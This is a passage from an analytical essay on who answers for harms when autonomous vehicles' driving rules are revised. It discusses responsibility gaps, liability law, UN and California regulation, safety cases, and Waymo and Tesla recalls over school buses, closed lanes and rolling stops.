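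Critics of adaptive ethics object that changing the rules makes it harder to find any of these people. To hold someone answerable for the car's decision, the cyclist has to know which rule the car was following, who chose that rule and whether they could have foreseen its effect.

After a public revision, the rule is on record, but the car may not have been following it. It might not have installed the update, or might have crossed a border and kept the previous country's settings. Many people also helped choose the rule. Researchers estimated the weights, officials picked the number and a legislature voted for it. If they published simulations of the new distance, they can hardly deny that they foresaw its effect, but legislators who saw only a weight in a formula could plead ignorance.

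A manufacturer that updates its own software should know which version each car was running, but outsiders depend on the manufacturer to tell them. An engineer may have shortened a distance setting to reduce waiting times, a manager may have approved the change as routine tuning, and a supplier may have written the code that estimates how far ahead the road is clear. Each of them can truthfully say that someone else knew more about part of the change.

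Runtime adjustment can make all three conditions fail at once. The car may have crossed the line because of a weight on delay that existed for only a few seconds, while the queue was growing. Engineers chose the procedure that produced that value, perhaps years earlier, but nobody chose the value itself. The engineers may never have considered how the procedure would respond to eleven impatient drivers on a bend.

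### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and roughly predict its behaviour. The maker or user of a lawnmower can meet that condition. But when a machine changes its own behaviour as it learns, its maker loses some of that control and foresight, and its user may never have had them. Matthias concluded that such machines would cause harms for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, adding that it makes no sense to punish the machine instead.

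One reply is that people can foresee a risk without foreseeing the particular crash. A maker can estimate how often its fleet will hit somebody without knowing whom. It chose to release the cars anyway, and it can answer for that choice. This reply is weaker if the cars can raise the risk themselves, unless the maker has set a limit. It also does not cover a maker that took every reasonable precaution but met a failure no competent engineer would have predicted. In that case perhaps nobody is to blame, as when a healthy driver has a first heart attack at the wheel.

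Others would separate payment from blame. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin suggested in 2015 that the users of automated vehicles could share responsibility for the risk through a tax or compulsory insurance. That would pay the cyclist's bills, but she still wouldn't know why the car was in her lane. John Danaher warned in 2016 that people may still want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, and may settle on a scapegoat. A remote supervisor who happened to be on duty would be an obvious candidate.

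The law can also name the answerable party in advance. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the legal standard. The company knows this before it puts any cars on the road, so it cannot later claim that the responsibility was a surprise. But it may owe compensation for behaviour it could not realistically have predicted, and paying that compensation is not an admission of guilt.

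Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are several responsibility gaps rather than one, including gaps in blame, in explanation and in people's awareness of their duty to prevent harm. This seems right, and it explains why replies to the problem often address different gaps. Insurance, for example, can compensate victims in full without explaining the decision that harmed them.

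### A crash two days after an update

When the car pulled out on 3 March, it had a view of 120 metres of empty road. While it was beside the lorry, the lorry's driver stepped down from the cab, and the car stopped to avoid hitting him. The cyclist came round the bend quickly, expecting a clear lane, and ran into the car 12 seconds after it pulled out.

An investigator would need the software version installed in that particular car, since some of the fleet may not have updated yet. If settings can change while the car is driving, the investigator would also need the weights and thresholds active when it pulled out. The sensor record has to go back to that moment too. A recording that starts seven seconds before the collision would show a stationary car and an approaching cyclist, but not the decision that put the car there. The investigator would also need the company's reason for shortening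 the distance, the name of whoever approved the change, and the test results that person relied on.

With these records, the investigator can work out whether the update made a difference. The table compares the actual case with two others.

| Clear road when the car pulled out | Under the old 150 m rule | Under the new 100 m rule | What needs explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 m | Crosses | Crosses | Why both rules allowed the manoeuvre |
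| 120 m | Waits | Crosses | Why somebody thought 100 m was enough |
| 90 m, which the car measured as 105 m | Waits | Crosses | The wrong measurement, and the lack of a margin for it |

The sensor error in the last row is an obvious fault, but under the old rule it would have done no harm. The people who approved the shorter distance should therefore have to explain why they left so little room for error, even if another team built the sensors.

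Who pays depends on where the crash happened. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker. The cyclist does not have to prove that the update was defective, although her compensation may fall if she was partly at fault. If the car's owner had failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety, the insurer would still pay her but could try to recover the money from the owner.

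In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable without proof of fault, up to a legal maximum, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. The technical supervisor could also be liable for their own mistakes. A new EU product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and prevents makers from escaping liability for defects introduced by their own later updates. If a maker fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective.

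In much of the United States, the cyclist would have to prove that somebody was negligent or that the car was defective, often by showing that a safer design was feasible. The revision could help her, because February's software was plainly feasible and would have kept the car behind the lorry. The maker might reply that February's version caused more collisions at the back of the queue. The court would then have to examine the same trade-off the engineers faced between the queue and the cyclist.

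It also matters who set the distance. Under the EU directive, a maker has a defence if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. If the law required every car to cross whenever it had 100 metres of clear road, the maker could use that defence, and the cyclist would have little prospect of suing the legislature instead. If the law only forbade crossing with less than 100 metres, the maker could have made its cars wait for 150, so the defence looks weak. Legislators who revise a rule should therefore decide whether they are setting a minimum or requiring cars to cross at that distance, because the wording can affect whether the maker is liable.

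### What the UN rules require

The UN rules approved on 24 June 2026 would make much of this evidence available. They require the maker to run an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle from development through to use on the road. The maker must also produce a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, describes the safety case as the centre of the scheme. The maker must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, but the rules set no numerical limits for its performance.

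Once the vehicles are on the road, the maker must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use the findings to improve its hazard analysis. Each vehicle also needs a data storage system that records safety-related information in a standard format and protects it from tampering. A May 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require vehicles to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. In the 3 March crash, that recording would have started five seconds too late to show the car pulling out.

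Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that systems must comply with traffic laws and be able to receive software updates. Under an earlier UN regulation, No. 156, makers must record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect and whether it affects anything an authority has approved. UN vehicle regulations also generally require a maker to notify the approval authority when it modifies an approved type, so that the authority can decide whether the approval still holds. A maker that shortened the distance from 150 metres to 100 should therefore have a dated document explaining why.

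Learning in service is harder to fit into this scheme. When the maker learns from its monitoring and issues an update, engineers can revise the safety case before the new behaviour reaches the road. If the car itself learns while driving, the safety case has to cover everything the car might learn. That is feasible if the car can only learn to leave more distance, but much harder if it can change the weight it gives to other people's safety.

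The rules take two legal forms, which take effect differently. One, the Global Technical Regulation, has existed since 24 June. Twelve parties voted for it, including China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States, and three abstained, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It binds no manufacturer directly, because each country must decide whether and how to put it into domestic law. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt it.

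The other form is a UN Regulation, which is binding in the countries that apply it, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, which gave them six months to object. Blocking it would take objections from more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement behind it. The regulation can therefore take effect around 30 January 2027 at the earliest, later than the "roughly one month" after the June vote that UN News reported. It will not apply in countries that have objected or have given notice that they will not apply it from that date. The EU, Japan and South Korea use this system, while the United States, China and Canada do not.

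The regulations will also change. Officials expect to put the guidance on interpreting them to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), and they foresee at least two rounds of amendments. Some of these could involve ethical choices. In May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision. A driver might one day have to trace their car's sharp braking for a hare to a definition agreed by a technical committee in Brussels.

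### Who receives the ticket in California

California has a more direct answer to who is responsible when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Under *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the officer can leave the notice with the car's registration papers or hand it to the company's representative at the scene. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous.

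Unlike an ordinary ticket, a notice carries no set fine and no points on a licence. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says it is unclear what action, if any, will follow. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the DMV has said it will investigate and may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company cannot fix the problem. A modest restriction on a whole fleet could matter far more to a company than a fine, but a threat the DMV rarely carries out would matter less.

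The notice records the alleged offence, the time, the place and the number plate. It need not include the software version, though the DMV can ask for it afterwards. Cars must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the manufacturer must keep the data for three years. Those 30 seconds would include the moment when the car pulled out in the 3 March crash.

California also requires a manufacturer to obtain approval before making any of seven changes, including adding a new type of road, raising the top speed by more than 15 mph and altering the days or hours of operation. The list does not include changes to how the cars weigh delay against risk, but the DMV could still intervene if it found that the new behaviour posed an unreasonable risk. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the regulations do not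 define "unreasonable risk", so a company may not know in advance when a small change has gone too far.

Changes in the law are easier to trace. The manufacturer must make any necessary update available by the date a new traffic rule takes effect. A customer's car must not drive itself until it has installed the update. If California made the 100-metre distance law, an investigator would at least know which rule the car should have been following on 3 March.

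The manufacturer still holds much of the evidence at first. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise. The car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. According to the Assembly's paper, Cruise lost its permit after claims that it had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Even a complete recording is of little use if the company can choose how much of it officials see. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sensibly makes it an offence for a company to withhold or misstate safety information.

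### Arguing for ethical choices in a safety case

A safety case normally argues that the risk is low enough, without explaining why the company put the remaining risk on one group and not another. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander propose adding that explanation. British law requires makers to reduce the overall risk from a system as far as is reasonably practicable. Menon and Alexander observe that several designs may meet this test but distribute the risk differently, so choosing among them is partly an ethical decision.

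They describe ten "risk profiles", each of which prioritises reducing a different kind of risk. In the lorry case, a company with a likelihood profile would focus on the most common collisions. These might be minor bumps at the back of the queue, which would favour the 100-metre distance. A severity profile would prioritise preventing catastrophic crashes. A profile they call "fairness in outcome" would reduce the highest individual risks first, which would favour keeping 150 metres if the oncoming cyclist faces the highest risk. The company has to state which profile it chose and why.

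The argument then rests on five main claims. The last column of the table applies them to the shorter distance.

| Claim | What the company must show | Possible evidence for the 100 m distance |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Its engineers followed professional ethical standards | Audits and signed reviews of the change |
| B1 | It has specified the car's ethical position, which fits local law and norms | A statement of how it weighed the queue against the cyclist, with the results of any public consultation |
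| C1 | It has carried that position through into the design | The chosen risk profile and the distance derived from it |
| D1 | The car behaves as the position requires | Tests in which the car waits when it has less than 100 m |
| E1 | It has looked for behaviour that conflicts with the position and dealt with it | Comparisons between the approved behaviour and anything the car has learned since |

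A written statement of the trade-off would help the investigator a great deal. If the company had written "we accept more risk to oncoming cyclists in return for fewer bumps in the queue", nobody could later present the change as routine tuning, and the cyclist would have something specific to dispute.

A company can complete the template with a bad reason. Menon and Alexander allow self-interested motives, such as avoiding damage to the company's reputation, because they want companies to disclose their real reasons. Claim B1 is meant to restrain such motives by requiring the car to fit legal, social and ethical norms, but the company writes the argument itself. In one of their examples, developers protect children over adults in a dilemma, which German law would forbid. An assessor would have to notice the conflict, because the argument's structure would look sound.

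Menon and Alexander also want people to have enough information to consent to the risks they bear. Publishing the argument informs the cyclist, but she can refuse the risk only by staying off the road. Her consent would have to come through some public process, which a safety case can inform but not replace. The proposal was also still a template, and they left applying it to a working case for future research.

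Claim E1 is the most demanding. It requires the company to compare the behaviour it originally built into the car with what the car might learn, and to reduce any conflict as far as is reasonably practicable. The company can do this for a car that learns how sharply to brake on wet leaves, but if a car can learn new priorities, there may be no obvious limit to the possible conflicts.

### Is a logged revision easier to account for than a driver's judgment?

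A human driver who had passed the lorry and hit the cyclist would probably say afterwards that the road had looked clear, and he might believe it and be wrong. He would have no record of how he weighed the queue against the risk, and nobody could put him back behind the lorry with the attitudes he had in February to see whether he would have waited.

Defenders of revision can reasonably claim that a car does better. If the company saved both versions of its software, an investigator can run both on the sensor record from 3 March. If the old version waits and the new one crosses, the update made the difference. The company's files should contain the reason for the change and the name of the person who approved it. The accountability objection therefore fails against a written revision that somebody logged, tested and approved, though it is a stronger objection to secrecy.

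The claim is only partly true when the rule is learned rather than written. Suppose the company trained its March software on recordings of skilled human drivers, and the new version happens to cross with less clear road than the old one. No line in the program contains the number 100, but the investigator can still compare the two versions and lengthen the clear road in ten-metre steps until the car crosses. The tests might show that it waits at 110 metres and crosses at 120.

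The car's records would not show why the learned system kept a particular distance, or whether it would keep the same distance at dusk or behind a bus. The system might offer an explanation in fluent English, but that explanation need not match the calculation that moved the car. The labels on the display that Kenny and colleagues built, for example, were mostly wrong. People at the company can answer for the training data, the tests and the decision to release the software, but they can't give a reason for choosing the distance because nobody chose it. The company could partly address this by setting a written minimum distance for the learned system, which somebody would then have to defend.

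If the car keeps learning while in use, even the side-by-side test may be impossible, because the version that pulled out in front of the cyclist may no longer exist by the time an investigator arrives. A regulator could require the car to save a copy of its settings whenever they change, and to stop learning as soon as it has a collision. Investigators could then tell which rule applied. But a person would have to approve each change before it took effect for them to know that somebody had chosen the rule and considered its effects, and the car would then no longer be adjusting its own priorities.

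## Can revised rules be relied on? Evidence from robotaxis

A company can log, test and approve a revision and still find that its cars behave differently on the road than it intended. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from robotaxis, mainly those of Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo has to report safety defects to the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so the public can read about several of its changes that went wrong.

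Most of these cases involve software corrections, not deliberate changes of ethical principle. Waymo, for example, had not decided that children getting off a bus deserved less protection. But in some cases the car had put one consideration above another, and engineers had to reverse the order. These cases help to show whether a company can get its cars to follow a chosen priority, though not whether that priority is right.

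### The school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for one, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. It drove past the front of the bus near students getting off, and then along the other side past the stop arm. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October, it noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and that similar earlier incidents were likely.

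Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form completed by the manufacturer and published by the regulator. The cars already had an instruction not to block priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software would sometimes treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to get out of its way.

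After the August release, the cars began to pass buses they should have waited for, even though the instruction about priority vehicles had not changed. Comparing the car's priorities before and after the release would not have revealed the problem. Engineers who change one part of the software therefore need to retest rules they did not mean to change.

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October. An internal committee approved a fix on 30 October, and every affected car received it between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of other vehicles' way. On 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, the company's Safety Board decided to issue a recall. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and put on record a fix they already had, so none had to go back to a garage. Waymo knew of 12 citations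 linked to the fault and no collisions. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) reports the company's statement that it believed the updates had meaningfully improved performance.

The school district in Austin, Texas, was not convinced. In November it had sent Waymo a list of 19 violations, five of them after the company gave an assurance on 5 November. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, since some cars may not have received it yet. On 24 November, NHTSA official Topka asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether Waymo would stop driving when children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested. The district was still making that request in January. By then it had recorded 23 violations, some after the recall, according to Education Week (2026).

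A failed update does not fully explain one of the later incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children on 12 January 2026. The car then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

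On this account, the car stopped correctly and drove on only after a person gave it a wrong answer. A child crossing the road would have been in the same danger whether the mistake was the car's or the person's. German law relies on a human supervisor to approve exceptions to traffic rules, so the supervisor's mistakes would also affect how reliable those rules are in practice.

### What the regulator is asking

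On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when every affected car was supposed to have the new software. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

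Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Without that total and the number of school buses the cars encountered, outsiders cannot calculate whether the violations became rarer.

The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November, and much more time has passed since the fix. Suppose there were 10 violations in those nine weeks and 20 in the next 36 school weeks. Two-thirds of the violations would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by half, from 1.1 to 0.56. If the fleet also encountered more buses each week as it grew, the rate per bus would have fallen further.

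Even on those invented figures, the result would be disappointing, because a fix for a known fault should remove nearly all the violations the fault had caused. Waymo's figure of no citations is encouraging but also hard to interpret. Police can issue a citation only if somebody reports the violation, so some violations may have gone uncited, and schools were closed for part of the time since March.

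### Closed freeway lanes and police officers

Waymo has had similar trouble on freeways. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

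In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The remedy addressed both problems and also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the new software.

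Eight more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes another update on 6 November, meant to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. The day after that, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove on to the shoulder.

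California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the areas where the company had offered it.

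On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, where the company reports no collisions or injuries. The other covers police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the update for hand-directed traffic on 6 November. As of 30 November, it was still working on a permanent remedy for closed lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

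Rivers puts each November recall at 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, mentions a report that gives 3,871, but that number probably came from the construction-zone filing of 2 July, which gives the same figure. The other totals differ because Waymo's fleet grew and each filing covers a different fault.

| Recall | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
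| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | Software, complete by 26 December 2024 |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Software, complete by 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Interim limits on where and when cars drive |
| Freeway construction zones, July 2026 | 3,871 | Software, complete by 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Freeway driving suspended, permanent remedy pending |
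| Police directing traffic, November 2026 | 4,488 | Software, complete by 6 November 2026 |

The freeway case is stronger evidence against relying on revised rules than the school-bus case, because Waymo corrected the cars' priorities and returned them to the freeway, yet they entered closed lanes again within months. The later incidents may have had a different cause, such as a cone layout that the June update did not cover. But whatever the cause, the update did not reliably keep the cars out of closed lanes, which is what construction workers need.

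Keeping the cars off freeways does achieve it. This applies, after the fact, the German ethics commission's advice to confine cars to traffic they can handle, but it leaves passengers with slower journeys or no service at all.

### Two deliberate changes of style

Tesla's "rolling stop" is a clearer example of a company choosing to trade one person's safety against another's time. From October 2020, some customers testing its Full Self-Driving Beta software could let their cars roll through all-way stop junctions at up to 5.6 mph. The car did this only on roads with speed limits of 30 mph or less, in good visibility, and when it detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The driver had to supervise throughout, so this was not an automated driving system in the sense used here.

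The people in the car saved a second or two at each junction, as did anyone waiting behind. Most of the added risk fell on pedestrians and cyclists the car had failed to detect, who would have had more time to get clear if it had stopped completely. Nobody consulted pedestrians before Tesla approved the change and the driver switched it on, much as the occupant of a car with an ethical knob would set it.

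American regulators don't approve such features in advance, and this one lasted for more than a year. After meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the feature with an update. It said it knew of no crashes or injuries. Pedestrians gain nothing from cars rolling through stop signs, though a defender could point out that many human drivers do it too. The problem continued after the update, and in February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles over faults that included entering junctions with stop signs without stopping completely.

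In 2025, Waymo changed how its cars drive. Chris Ludwick, one of its product managers, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" and needed this to expand in busy San Francisco. A car that waits for a perfect gap can hold up traffic, and other drivers may take risks to get round it. A more assertive car might turn across traffic when the next oncoming vehicle is four seconds away instead of six.

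Passengers get shorter trips, people behind them save time, and Waymo can carry more customers with the same fleet. The oncoming driver has less room if the car misjudges the gap, and so does a cyclist hidden behind that driver. Waymo approved the change itself. California's list of changes that need permission does not cover driving style, and Waymo does not appear to have published a comparison of the risks to each group before and after the change.

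The school-bus violations and this new assertiveness both date from 2025, but Waymo's filing attributes the violations to the new method of prediction and does not mention driving style.

NHTSA could object to Tesla's setting because it plainly broke traffic law. A car that accepts a shorter gap may break no law, so a regulator has much weaker grounds to object, even if the change puts more people in danger. If governments want to review deliberate changes in how cars divide risk, they can't rely on traffic offences to find them.

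### Updates that worked and crash rates

Recalls are a biased sample of revisions, because companies don't have to report updates that work as planned. One recall, however, describes an apparent success. Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars had 16 known collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo reports that software installed across the fleet by 26 December 2024 "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025. The filing doesn't give collision rates before and after the update, so it doesn't show how large the improvement was.

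Waymo's strongest evidence is its overall crash record. Rivers cites the company's September 2026 figure that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In comparisons of this kind, Waymo's researchers count all crashes, whoever was at fault, and divide the total by the miles driven without anyone at the wheel. They compare this rate with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities, built from police reports and traffic estimates. They adjust the benchmark for the streets where Waymo drives most and, for some kinds of crash, for unreported ones.

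The adjustments are reasonable, but they affect the result and Waymo's own staff make them. Serious crashes are also rare. An earlier comparison, covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, found 85% fewer of them. If human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes, a fall of 85% would leave 6 and a fall of 95% would leave 2. That difference of four crashes could be due partly to better software and partly to chance. Still, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study, which Waymo did not run, also found that Waymo's cars ran into other vehicles far less often than human drivers did. A gap as large as Waymo reports would be hard to explain by errors in the benchmark alone.

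This record supports the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers overall, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a particular revision worked. The total combines many versions of the software and doesn't count cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. The cars could therefore become safer on average even as an update made them worse around school buses.

A low crash rate across five cities also doesn't show whether a car took enough care in a particular situation. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

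### What a fair test would measure

A fair test has to focus on the situations the revision affects. For school buses, it should count violations per thousand stopped buses the cars meet, rather than per million miles. For the lorry, if the required view falls from 150 metres to 100, the change matters only when the car can see between 100 and 150 metres of clear road. If that happens in 5% of encounters, including the other 95% in the average will make even a dangerous revision look harmless.

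Before release, the company should write down what it expects to improve, who might be worse off and what result would make it withdraw the change. It can then run the old and new versions on recorded encounters, and stage the difficult ones on a closed track. It also needs to check related rules, even those the change doesn't target. For example, the August 2025 release was about prediction, but a test of it would have needed to include a car waiting for a school bus.

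After release, the company needs a comparison group, because traffic, school terms and fleet size change over time. Suppose violations fall from 10 to 3 per thousand buses in districts with the new software, and from 10 to 8 over the same weeks in districts still waiting for it. The rate would probably have fallen by about 2 without the update, so the update accounts for a fall of roughly 5. Updating one district at a time would also help people who have to anticipate what the cars will do. The company would be wrong to delay an urgent fix for the sake of the comparison, but a release that takes 12 days, like Waymo's in November 2025, still allows a brief one.

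The results should be separate for each group that gains or loses. For the shorter distance behind the lorry, the company could report:

| Who is affected | What to measure per 1,000 affected encounters |
|---|---|
| Passengers and the queue | Seconds of waiting, collisions from behind, drivers who pull out around the car |
| Oncoming cyclists | Collisions, emergency braking or swerving, closest distance to the car |
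| Oncoming drivers | Collisions, emergency braking |
| Remote staff | Wrong answers, time taken to reply |

A single total could hide a shift of harm from one row to another. If the revision prevented ten minor bumps in the queue and caused one serious injury to a cyclist, the number of collisions would fall by nine. Whether that is acceptable is an ethical question, and the public can't debate it if the company publishes only the total.

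The test also has to be large enough. If cars meet n stopped buses and pass none of them illegally, we can be about 95% confident that the true violation rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 buses without a violation, or ten weeks for a fleet that meets 300 a week. Showing that it is below one in ten thousand would take 100 weeks, and a single violation would lengthen the test. For events this rare, regulators will have to combine road data with simulation and track tests.

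Someone other than the company should check the count. Austin's buses have cameras on their stop arms, so the district could record violations whether or not Waymo noticed them. The monitoring that the UN rules require could supply similar evidence in countries that adopt them, if authorities publish enough of it.

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers is also useful, but it doesn't show whether an update improved the robotaxis. Suppose human drivers illegally pass 20 of every thousand stopped buses and robotaxis pass 5. The robotaxis are doing better than the human drivers, but if they passed only 1 in a thousand before the latest update, the update has made them worse and the company should withdraw it.
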